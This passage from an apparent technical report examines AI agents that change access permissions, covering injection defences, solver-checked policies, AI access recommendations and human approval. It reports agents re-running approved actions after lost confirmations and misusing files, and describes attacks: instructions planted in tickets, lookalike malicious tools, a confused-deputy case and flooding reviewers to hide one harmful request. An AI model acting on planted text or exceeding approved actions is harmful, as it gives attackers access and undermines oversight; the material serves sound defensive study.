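 and identity_id in ["u-2041", "u-3377"]
```

Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the code blocks any call that matches no rule. The code can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else. A company can also add permanent rules that the task's policy cannot override, such as one that protects the emergency account.

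The agent often learns which permissions it needs only as it works. When the request is "deal with this ticket", the first policy might permit only reading the ticket. Progent therefore lets the model propose a new policy after each step. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the new policy requires approval, and text in a ticket cannot widen the agent's permissions without that approval.

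Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, and Agent Security Bench has ten other scenarios. The agent and the policy writer both ran on GPT-4o.

| | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |

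The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Claude Sonnet 4 was already more resistant, and Progent reduced the attack success rate on it from 6.8% to 0.5%.

In these tests the system automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The safeguard against widening therefore did nothing, and the improvement came from the model-written policies. On AgentDojo, the first policy without any updates reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attacks succeeded.

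Only 6% of updates needed approval, so reviewing the expansions took little effort, but an access agent might need approval more often. The AgentDojo set-up always permitted harmless read-only tools. A list of everyone who can administer the payroll is useful to an attacker, though, so a company may want to restrict reading too.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a critique of several defences, objects that Progent depends on a language model to ignore malicious text when it updates the policy. The objection seems to concern a version without the check on expansions, but it still applies to any company that approves every expansion automatically. Models also make mistakes when they write access policies, as the previous section showed, and a check on expansions would not catch a first policy that is already too broad.

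Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules blocked these attacks too. An access agent usually has a short, stable list of tools, so writing its most important rules by hand is realistic.

### Tracking where information came from

Progent checks each call mainly by its name and arguments. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which also considers what the agent read beforehand. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules that individual agents cannot change.

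In SEAgent, each tool, agent and database has labels. A tool's labels cover whether it reads, writes or executes something, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy. While the agent works, SEAgent records each flow of information as a link in a graph. One rule blocks a call if unfiltered information from outside has reached the agent and the call would change something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another stops an untrusted agent from using a sensitive tool, either directly or by having a trusted agent call it (a confused deputy problem involving two agents).

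On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to zero. It also stopped every attack on an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. Ji, Wu and colleagues had no large benchmark for the confused deputy problem, so they worked through a single case, which SEAgent blocked.

SEAgent raised no false alarms on ordinary tasks with one or two tools from API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use. On tasks with three or more tools, the false alarm rate was 5.13%, or two cases. Both occurred because the agent had read Wikipedia, which carried the "unfiltered" label, before recording health data or booking an appointment. In the one-round tests, the agent made 71% of its tool calls correctly on two-tool tasks, compared with 79% without SEAgent, but it did slightly better with SEAgent on the other tasks.

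The Wikipedia cases point to a serious difficulty for access agents. A help-desk agent's job is to read tickets that other people wrote and then change access. If the company labels ticket text as unfiltered, SEAgent's rule blocks nearly all of that work, but labeling it as trusted removes the protection. SEAgent can also ask the user instead of blocking, which is probably the right setting here, but the protection then depends on the user answering correctly. A user who chooses "always allow this pattern" creates a permanent exception.

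Unlike Progent and ScopeGate, SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, so a company that mislabels a powerful new tool may get no protection from the existing rules. In the tests, a model proposed the labels and people corrected them, so the zero rates were measured with labels that people had checked.

### Proving that a policy grants nothing new

Progent's test for wider permissions also works on the policies that govern people. A policy change grants new permissions only if the new policy allows a request that the old one refuses. A solver, the kind of program that located faulty statements in the CloudFix study, can search for such a request. If it proves that none exists, the change grants no new permissions.

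Suppose a company wants to tighten the rule on who may edit employees' bank details:

- **Old policy:** the person works in Payroll and is on the office network.
- **New policy:** the person works in Payroll and has confirmed the sign-in with a code from their phone.

The change looks stricter. Let D mean that the person is in Payroll, O that they are on the office network, and M that they have used a phone code. The solver looks for a case in which the new policy is true and the old one false:

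**(D and M) and not (D and O)**

The first part holds only if D is true. The second part then requires O to be false, so the formula simplifies to D and M and not O. The solver returns an example of someone the old policy refused but the new one allows: a payroll employee at home who has used a phone code.

If the company had added the phone code and kept the office condition, the formula would be:

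**(D and O and M) and not (D and O)**

The first part requires D and O to both be true, and the second requires that they are not both true. No request can satisfy both parts, so the revised policy grants nothing new.

A person could check three yes-or-no conditions by hand, because they have only eight combinations. Real policies contain lists, numbers and patterns such as "any resource whose name begins with payroll", which allow far too many possible requests to test one by one. A solver checks all of them at once, which gives a stronger guarantee than CloudFix's approach of testing a sample.

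Commercial tools already do this. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer has a check called CheckNoNewAccess, which compares an updated policy with the existing one and fails if the update could grant anything new. Another check tests whether a policy allows any action the company has listed as critical. Amazon also publishes open-source tools that analyze policies written in Cedar, one of the policy languages in the *Reparo* tests, by translating them into formulas for a solver. An access agent's harness could run such a comparison on every policy the model drafts and send a human reviewer any that grant new access.

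Solvers can also compare sequences of actions. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn written procedures into two separate sets of formal rules, then used a solver to search for sequences, up to a fixed length, that one set permitted and the other did not. Any such sequence exposed a mistake in at least one set. A company could use this method to test a rule such as "read the usage log again before each removal", which depends on the order of calls. The method would not catch the same mistake in both sets.

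A proof applies only to the policies that the solver receives. If the formula leaves out a nested group or an exception stored in another system, the comparison can be logically correct and still wrong about what people can do.

A change that grants nothing new can still be unsafe. For example, removing the emergency account from the payroll database passes the test because it gives nobody new access. To check removals, the company needs to run the comparison in reverse and look for a request that the old policy allows and the new one denies. It can then require that no such request comes from the emergency account.

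### Permitted changes that rest on wrong answers

A rule check examines only the calls it receives. The faulty payroll query missed three people who should lose access, so the agent never sends a call to remove them and the check has nothing to block.

A wrong answer can also produce a call that breaks no rule. Suppose the payroll database stopped sending its usage logs in August, but J. Doe has run the payroll every month since. The agent proposes removing J. Doe's role. The tool is on the list, the account exists and is not protected, the administrator has the right to make the change, and nobody ends up with conflicting permissions. The code that checks the rules could look up J. Doe's last use, but it would read the same incomplete log. It therefore allows the removal, and J. Doe can't run the next payroll.

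Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for attacks, which is that Progent cannot stop an attacker who persuades the agent to choose badly among actions the task requires. The agent can also make such a choice by mistake. A policy written for the request "remove dormant administrators" has to permit removing administrators, so the agent could still remove J. Doe after wrongly concluding that J. Doe is dormant.

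Some rules can limit the damage without checking whether the agent's answer is right. One might escalate any request that removes more than five people, and another might require at least two active payroll administrators to remain. The code must apply these limits to the whole proposed change, because each of sixteen removals could look harmless on its own. A third rule could require the usage log to have entries from every week of the period before anyone is counted as dormant. That rule would have preserved J. Doe's access, but someone would have had to anticipate the failure to write it.

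## When the AI judges who should have access

The payroll administrator has already decided that everyone who has not used their payroll access for 90 days should lose it. The agent only has to carry out that decision, and anyone can check its work against the directory and the usage log. If she instead asks, "Who no longer needs payroll access?", the agent has to make the decision itself, and no log records who needs access.

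In access reviews, AI now recommends whether each person should keep their access, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation. Some products also let AI allow or deny individual access requests as soon as they arrive.

### Recommendations in access reviews

Microsoft's *Access Review Agent* describes an agent for access reviews that the company launched in preview in September 2025. Once a day, the agent looked for open reviews, gathered information about each person, and recommended approving or denying their access. The reviewer then discussed the recommendations with the agent in a Teams chat and made the final decision.

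A language model ran the chat, but it did not choose the recommendations. A fixed scoring formula did that, using signals such as these:

- whether the person had signed in
- whether their account was enabled and they still worked for the company
- whether they had changed jobs in the past 30 days
- how closely they were connected to others with the same access
- what reviewers had decided in earlier rounds

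The language model wrote a short justification from the signals, and this was the main evidence the reviewer saw. The usage signal was sign-ins, so a member of Night Support who never opened the payroll database could still have looked active.

The agent could review membership of ordinary groups, but not Entra roles, Azure roles or groups with eligible membership, so it never advised on much of the access most relevant to this report. Microsoft decided against a general release after hearing from customers and set 27 March 2026 as the end of the preview. It removed the agent's section from its guide on 1 April, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026). Microsoft said it would use what it had learned in its standard access reviews.

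Okta's *Governance analyzer* describes a feature that shows reviewers when a person last used their access, how they received it, what earlier reviewers decided, and whether the person has since changed department. A yellow warning appears if the last use was more than 90 days ago or less recent than the organisation's average. The comparison with the average will nearly always flag somebody, however active everyone is.

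A machine-learning model then recommends approving or revoking the access. If the access breaks a separation-of-duties rule, the recommendation is always to revoke. Reviewers see the recommendations by default starting with the general release, which Okta scheduled for August 2026. A company can hide them or turn the model off, as Okta's *How to Hide or Disable Access Certifications Governance Analyzer Recommendations and Insights* explains.

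Other vendors use different methods. SailPoint shows a thumbs-up if more than 70% of a person's peer group have the same access, and a thumbs-down otherwise. Lumos' *Get Started with Agentic Access Reviews* describes an agent that can also answer "Review" when it needs more information, which leaves the decision to the reviewer.

### Recording when a reviewer disagrees

A company can check whether its reviewers think for themselves by counting how often they override the AI. Microsoft stores the recommendation, the decision, the justification and the reviewer's name in one record, so an override is easy to find. Administrators can also ask Security Copilot about overrides. The withdrawn agent's recommendations could differ from those on the ordinary review page, so an auditor counting overrides would have needed to know which recommendation the reviewer had seen.

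SailPoint's *AI-Driven Identity Security Reports* lists columns for the recommended decision, its reasons, and whether the software generated an automatic decision that the reviewer accepted. Okta's *Column reference* lists columns in its report on past reviews for the reviewer, the decision and the justification, but none for the recommendation, so that report alone can't show whether a reviewer overrode the recommendation.

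Some access review settings can turn a recommendation into a decision without anyone noticing. In Microsoft's access reviews, a company can choose to apply the recommendation when a reviewer doesn't respond, according to Mondoo's *accessReviewScheduleSettings*. An older Microsoft record format left the reviewer's name empty in such cases, according to Microsoft's *accessReviewDecision resource type (deprecated)*. SailPoint offers a setting that marks every item that has a thumbs-up recommendation as approved before the reviewer looks at it, according to its *Making Access Decisions*.

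### Allowing or denying a single request

Vendors also advertise AI that decides on access requests directly. ConductorOne's *C1 at RSAC 2026* promotes agents that handle approvals under a company's policies. Salesforce's *Smarter Access Governance* describes AI that assesses policy and risk, then approves the request instantly or escalates it. In one example, a request for financial records made at an unusual time and place goes to a person.

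In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), Groschupp, Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Huawei tested this kind of decision on phone apps. They collected 307 valid submissions from smartphone users in the US and UK. Each participant wrote a privacy statement, a short description of what they were willing to share, and then decided whether popular apps should have access to things like their location, contacts or microphone. In total, the participants made 14,682 decisions on 111 tasks.

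Six models decided the same tasks as the participants, without seeing any privacy statements. They matched the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 did best. But a model that usually matches the majority can still disagree with an individual on most tasks. Mistral Medium 3 matched only 27% of one participant's decisions.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o and Mistral each participant's privacy statement. This table compares the models' decisions with the participants' own:

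| Model | Same decision | Model allowed, user denied | Model denied, user allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 16.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o with statement | 70.4% | 10.4% | 19.2% |
| Mistral | 67.4% | 10.1% | 22.5% |
| Mistral with statement | 69.9% | 6.4% | 23.7% |

The average gain was small, but agreement rose by as much as 55 percentage points for some participants and fell by as much as 33 for others. Participants whose agreement rose most tended to hold strong views and act on them. Some of those whose agreement fell most had written statements that contradicted their own decisions.

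#### Disagreement and persuasion

Participants also saw some of GPT-4o's decisions along with its reasons. In 611 of these cases, the model had allowed what the participant had denied, or the reverse. After reading the reasons, participants preferred the model's choice 49% of the time, rejected it 42%, and were unsure about the rest. They accepted 60% of its decisions to deny something they had allowed, but only 27% of its decisions to allow something they had denied.

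This could mean that the model was often right, or that it wrote convincing explanations. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. The same doubt applies to any access review in which a manager reads a fluent justification before deciding.

#### Why personalisation can be less safe

Six of the tasks were requests that the researchers considered clearly unnecessary, such as one unrelated to what the user was doing. Participants still allowed 45% of these requests. A model that learns to agree with such users will allow more unnecessary requests. One participant's statement began, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs". A model that follows this statement closely gets a better agreement score but gives away more data.

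Personalisation made GPT-4o safer on these tasks but made Mistral less safe. The share of cases in which Mistral allowed something the user had denied doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%. An access agent could go wrong in a similar way if a manager told it that team members should get whatever access they request. The agent's preferences should come from company policy instead, because a payroll data leak would harm other people as well as the manager.

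The study is good evidence that a model can apply common sense to familiar requests, but weak evidence about privileged access. A phone user is mostly deciding about their own data, while a payroll administrator can change everyone's salary. The apps were also among the most popular in their categories, so the models already had information about them, but a model would have none about a company's own payroll system unless somebody described it. Finally, the researchers assumed that no app would try to manipulate the model, whereas the tickets an access agent reads might be written to manipulate it.

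### False allows and false denies

An accuracy score gives equal weight to two very different mistakes. A false allow gives someone access they should not have, or lets them keep it. A false deny refuses or removes access they need. People usually complain about a false deny, but hardly anyone complains about having too much access, so a false allow can last for years.

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained small models to decide whether someone in a given role may ask a given question. Their invented companies each have 20 roles, and managers inherit their subordinates' permissions. The researchers used two sets of questions, one adapted from an existing collection and one that GPT-4.1 mini wrote.

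The most accurate model on each set of questions was right about 90% of the time. But ModernBERT Large, the best on the adapted questions, allowed 18.9% of the requests it should have refused and refused 4.7% of those it should have allowed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best on the new questions, these rates were 25.2% and 2.0%. The rate at which Llama wrongly allowed requests also varied greatly between training runs and company structures.

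These models refused almost every request from a role that did not exist in the company. They did worse with real roles that lacked permission for the question, refusing 81% and 75% of those requests respectively. This case is also more realistic, because an employee who asks for too much access usually has a real job title.

The models did worst when the researchers corrupted the role's name, such as by writing "01.02" for role 1.2. ModernBERT Large refused 49% of these requests and Llama 3.1 8B refused 31.5%. Code that compares the name with a list of valid roles would refuse them all. In a separate test, a smaller Llama model resisted 70% of attempts to manipulate it, such as a false claim to have the CEO's authority. Training on examples of such attempts raised this to 87%.

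*Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests access decisions for connected home devices, such as whether a child may watch television on a school night. Its system, LACE, uses fixed rules for simple requests and a language model for ambiguous ones. On 1,000 requests that people had labelled, DeepSeek-V3 was right 88% of the time when it received the relevant policies, and 86% when the system had to find them itself.

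Cheng and colleagues report precision and recall but no separate rates of false allows and false denies. Those rates can be worked out from the figures for the full task, which are 86% accuracy, 0.70 precision and 0.85 recall. Let p be the share of requests in the class that precision and recall describe:

1. The model missed 15% of that class, or 0.15p of all requests.
2. For every 70 requests it correctly put in the class, it wrongly added 30. That makes 0.85p × 30/70, or about 0.36p.
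3. Together these errors are 14% of all requests, so 0.51p = 0.14 and p is about 0.27.
4. The wrongly added requests are therefore about 10% of the total. They come from the other 73% of requests, which gives an error rate of about 14%.

The paper doesn't state whether the class is "allow" or "deny", but that hardly matters here because one error rate is about 14% and the other is 15%.

The phone results can be put on the same scale. Participants denied about 56% of requests overall, so the personalised GPT-4o allowed roughly 19% of the requests they denied and denied roughly 43% of those they allowed.

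| Test | False allows | False denies |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT Large, adapted company questions | 18.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new company questions | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, home devices | about 14–15% | about 14–15% |
| GPT-4o with statement, phone permissions | about 19% | about 43% |

The last row measures disagreement with users, who were sometimes wrong. All the models are old or small, and current ones would probably do better. Still, these rates are far too high for an agent that grants privileged access on its own.

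A company can reduce wrongful approvals by accepting more wrongful denials. Groschupp and colleagues tried accepting the personalised GPT-4o's "allow" only when the model was fully confident, and its "deny" at 50% confidence or more. The model then decided 64% of cases, left the rest to the user, and never allowed anything the user had denied. However, 30% of its decisions denied something the user had allowed. They chose these thresholds using the same data, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The method also needs confidence scores that rise with the share of users who agree with the model. GPT-4o's did, but GPT-4.1's did not, and GPT-5 did not provide the necessary probabilities.

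LACE checks the model's decision with a rule engine that evaluates the same request. If the two disagree, the system rejects the decision or has the model try again. This works when the policy contains a clear condition, such as a time of day. It helps less when the policy depends on whether a situation is an emergency, because someone or something has to supply that answer to the rule engine.

### Arguments for and against AI judgement

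The main argument for AI judgement is that people often judge badly. Bawa (2025) announced Microsoft's agent in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*, and described reviewers who face long lists with little context and approve them without much thought. Bawa was promoting a product, but the phone study also suggests that people judge badly. Participants denied only 55% of the clearly unnecessary requests, while the personalised GPT-4o denied 86.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, given no personal information, denied all six.

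AI can also save time on routine approvals. A new payroll clerk who needs the same access as every other clerk gains nothing from waiting two days for a manager's approval. The models in Cheng and colleagues' study took two to four seconds. But a company can often write a fixed rule for such simple cases. AI judgement is most useful for requests that rules don't cover well, but its errors are also hardest to detect in those requests.

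One objection is that nobody has a list of correct answers to test the AI against. Groschupp and colleagues call the ideal set of decisions unobtainable and use three substitutes: users' choices, users' later feedback, and a small set of clear cases. Access reviews have the same problem. Past approvals are the obvious substitute, but many came from the hurried reviewers AI is supposed to help. In Okta's product, an earlier approval can produce a green checkmark, so a careless approval can count in favor of the next one.

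Comparing people with their peers can also preserve old mistakes. If everyone in Night Support has payroll access that only three of them need, each person's access looks normal for the group. Models also have tendencies of their own, although Salesforce argues that AI removes human bias from these decisions. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 denied only three of the six clearly unnecessary phone requests.

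AI also can't weigh a need that nobody has written down. Someone may have payroll access because they run the year-end tax statements or cover for a colleague on parental leave. Their manager might know this, but if nobody recorded it, the directory won't show it, and more data about sign-ins and departments won't help.

Okta disclaims all liability for how reviewers use its recommendations, and SailPoint tells reviewers that they remain responsible for their decisions. Decisions made in the chat with Microsoft's agent went through under the reviewer's identity. Holding reviewers responsible is fair if they had the time and information to disagree. But if the software approves items in advance or acts when nobody responds, no person has judged the case, even though the company has a named reviewer.

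The evidence supports using AI to point out doubtful privileged access and explain its reasons, but not letting AI grant or renew that access alone. Automatic removal can also cause serious harm, though it looks safer because it reduces the number of administrators.

### Unused but needed

Removing the payroll database's emergency account would be a mistake, but an access review could describe the account accurately and still make it look like an ideal candidate for removal. Okta's usage check would show a warning. The account has no recent sign-ins and probably no department or manager, so Microsoft's agent would also flag it as inactive and out of place. SailPoint's comparison would either find no peers or give the account a thumbs-down.

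The company hopes this account will go unused for months, and a sudden sign-in would be the reason to investigate. Removing the account is a false deny, and nobody would notice until normal sign-in failed, when the administrators might have no other way in.

A language model might guess the account's purpose from a name such as "payroll-emergency", but an attacker could choose that name too. The company can instead record a purpose, an owner and a review date whenever it grants privileged access. For most of the sixteen identities, the reviewer would check whether the recorded purpose still applies. For the emergency account, the owner would confirm that the company still needs the account, that its password is secure, and that the account works.

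## Human approval of proposed changes

A human approver can catch mistakes that pass every rule check. For example, an agent may propose removing J. Doe's access to the payroll system based on an incomplete usage log. The system's owner may know that J. Doe runs the payroll every month, but can stop the removal only if the request names J. Doe and the owner reads it.

Many agents don't ask for approval unless a developer sets them up to. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) looked at how MCP tool servers and the applications that connect to them handle destructive actions. Most defaults on each side leave confirmation to the other. Of 16 software development kits, 12 offered an approval option or a place to insert a check before a tool call, but none required approval by default.

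### What an approval must specify

Suppose the agent wants to take u-2041 out of Night Support, and the payroll owner, L. Bianchi, agrees. If the harness stores only the word "approved", the agent could use that consent to remove somebody else, or to remove u-2041 again next month. A safer record might look like this:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "ap-7731",
  "requested_by": "m.rossi",
  "approved_by": "l.bianchi",
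  "operation": "remove_group_member",
  "arguments": {
    "identity_id": "u-2041",
    "group_id": "night-support"
  },
  "evidence_hash": "9f2c41...",
  "expires": "2026-12-01T10:05:00Z",
  "uses_allowed": 1,
  "uses_started": 0
}
```

Just before the call runs, ordinary code compares its operation and arguments with the record and blocks it if anything differs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend showing the reviewer the call as the system recorded it, rather than the agent's description of it, and checking the call again if its arguments change after the review. Some tools let the reviewer edit an action before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The approval then has to cover the edited version, which should go through the rule check again.

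The evidence hash is a short code calculated from the usage data that Bianchi saw. If u-2041 opens the payroll database before the removal runs, the recalculated hash will be different, and the harness will send the removal back to Bianchi for approval. The expiry time limits the harm from changes that the usage data wouldn't show, such as u-2041 moving to a job that needs payroll access.

Comparing calls is hard because two differently written calls can have the same effect, such as when one identifies a person by number and the other identifies the same person by email address. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, converted calls into a standard form designed for each tool. This reduced the share of equivalent calls that the software failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%, and the software never matched two calls with different effects.

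### One approval, several executions

The limit on uses matters when a reply goes missing. If the directory removes u-2041 from the group but its confirmation never reaches the agent, the agent can't tell whether the removal worked and may try again.

The second attempt does nothing if u-2041 is still out of the group. But if a manager has noticed the mistake and put u-2041 back, the second attempt removes them again, although Bianchi approved only one removal. Repeated grants are more dangerous, because repeating an approved grant could give a contractor the payroll role again after someone has withdrawn it.

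In a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome uncertain in four ways. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The researchers created the uncertainty deliberately, so these aren't rates for ordinary use.

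Single-use tokens don't stop an agent from repeating an approved action, because the server may issue a new token for the same approval when the agent asks again. In the tests, a system that tracked only tokens issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. Progent's task-specific rules didn't stop repeats either, because they check whether an action is allowed, not how many times it has run.

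The remedy is a counter that the model can't change:

1. When Bianchi approves the removal, the harness creates one record for that decision. A repeated request for the same decision returns the existing record.
2. Before sending the removal, the harness marks the approval's one use as started. The database makes this change in a single step, so if two copies of the agent try at once, only one succeeds.
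3. The harness sends the removal with a key, which is a unique label derived from the record.
4. When the directory confirms the removal with the same key, the harness marks the use as complete.
5. If no confirmation arrives, the harness tries again with the same key. A directory that recognises the key returns its earlier result and doesn't repeat the removal.

Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the software at different points in 12,000 tests, and no approved action took effect more often than its approval allowed. However, this depends on the target system using the keys, and duplicates appeared again with one that ignored them. If a company's directory doesn't support such keys, the harness should have someone look into a missing confirmation before it retries.

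The counter also has to keep its value through a rollback, in which the harness returns the agent to an earlier point after an error. A rollback deletes the later part of the conversation, including any sign that the agent has already used the approval. Shah and Kathrotia scripted 20 runs with this fault. Code that checked a separately stored count caught all the reused approvals, while checking only a log of tool calls missed them.

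### What reviewers need to see

An exact record does not help if the reviewer approves something harmful. Hossain and colleagues tested how the design of the approval prompt affects such decisions in an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

In one example, the user wants the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

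| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

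Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last interface used only facts already in the log, connecting them in a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the supporting steps. After statistical adjustment, its users approved harmful requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower than people who used the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the true effect could be zero.

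The results also varied by type of violation:

| Violation | Approved with the log | Approved with the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the request itself | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Visible only from earlier steps | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Any type, in a 12-step task | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Dependent on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The first two rows cover all the violations, and the other two overlap with them. The numbers are too small to establish that the statement helps more with one type than another. The statement made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of steps, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain several steps.

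An access change can affect people whom the request doesn't name. Suppose the agent adds a contractor to a group called Reporting and later asks to give Reporting the payroll role. An approval prompt that shows only the second change doesn't mention the contractor. A better prompt would state that approving the change gives the contractor the payroll role.

The participants were not professional reviewers, and they saw harmful requests far more often than an administrator normally would. Hossain and colleagues also didn't test incorrect consequence statements, which might mislead people more than a plain log does.

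### Rules that people write in advance

Users could also decide once, in a written rule, what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with two other methods. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

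The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the others, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Step-by-step approval | Model review first | Participant's own rules |
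|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions shown in prompts | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Share of those approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The written rules blocked less because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules prompted participants about 199 of the 245 overreaching actions, and participants approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "never" rules blocked 31.

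If these participants had approved prompts at the step-by-step group's rate of 40.3%, they would have let through about 80 actions instead of 133. Including the 15 automatic ones, about 95 of the 245 actions would have gone through and 61% would have been blocked. That is about the same as under step-by-step approval, so the difference in how participants answered prompts accounts for essentially the whole gap.

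Yan could not determine why people with written rules approved more. The number of prompts is probably not the reason, because they saw fewer (10.9 on average) than the step-by-step group (18). "Never" rules would raise the approval rate by removing prompts for whole categories that people wanted to refuse, but the total blocked was still lower even with those automatic refusals counted. Perhaps participants felt that their rules had already screened the requests.

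The adjusted difference from step-by-step approval was about 20 percentage points and remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference from model review did not remain reliable after that correction. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company can't judge its approval process by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

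A rule such as "ask before removing anyone" requires a person to decide on each removal the payroll agent proposes, while "never remove a protected account" rules out one kind of removal in advance.

### Signs that reviewers stop reading

A reviewer who has approved a hundred sound requests may stop reading new ones. The evidence comes from records of real behaviour, self-reports, an experiment and a simulation, none of which directly concerns privileged access.

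The largest set of records is from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

The study was observational, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Some of their evidence suggests that better code is not the full explanation. The submissions did not get smaller, and approval rose more with each reviewer's experience than with the date. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, but none of these findings measures how many faults they missed.

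*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without case-by-case approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains. The reports help identify how approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because people mostly publish reports when something goes wrong.

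For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said of repeated, similar requests, "I stopped caring".

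About 77% of survey respondents said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is a more encouraging result for access work. But people probably overstate how attentive they are when reporting on themselves, and the survey may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that people approved 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts in actual use. Most of the requests were probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company also ran a test with dangerous commands. According to the website Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

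This is the most direct evidence of fatigue within a session, although it comes from a company arguing for automatic review of its own product. The commands were also aimed at programmers, and a payroll owner might recognise a colleague's name more easily than a programmer recognises a harmful command.

### When more review makes things worse

Sending a reviewer more requests can increase the number of dangerous ones that get through if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026) explored this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulation based on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. A guard that combines fixed rules with a language model scores each action for risk. It lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a simulated reviewer.

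The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, reliability r falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%:

**r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

Here n is the number of reviews so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan then looked for the share of actions the guard should send to the reviewer:

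| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan did not fit the formula to real people. The result is a useful warning, but a company can't work out from it how many requests its payroll owner can handle.

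The simulation also suggests an attack in which someone hides one harmful request among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless requests and a guard that referred 88% of them to the reviewer, the reviewer approved the harmful one in 40% of cases. With a guard that referred 26%, the reviewer never approved it, because too few requests reached the reviewer to cause fatigue.

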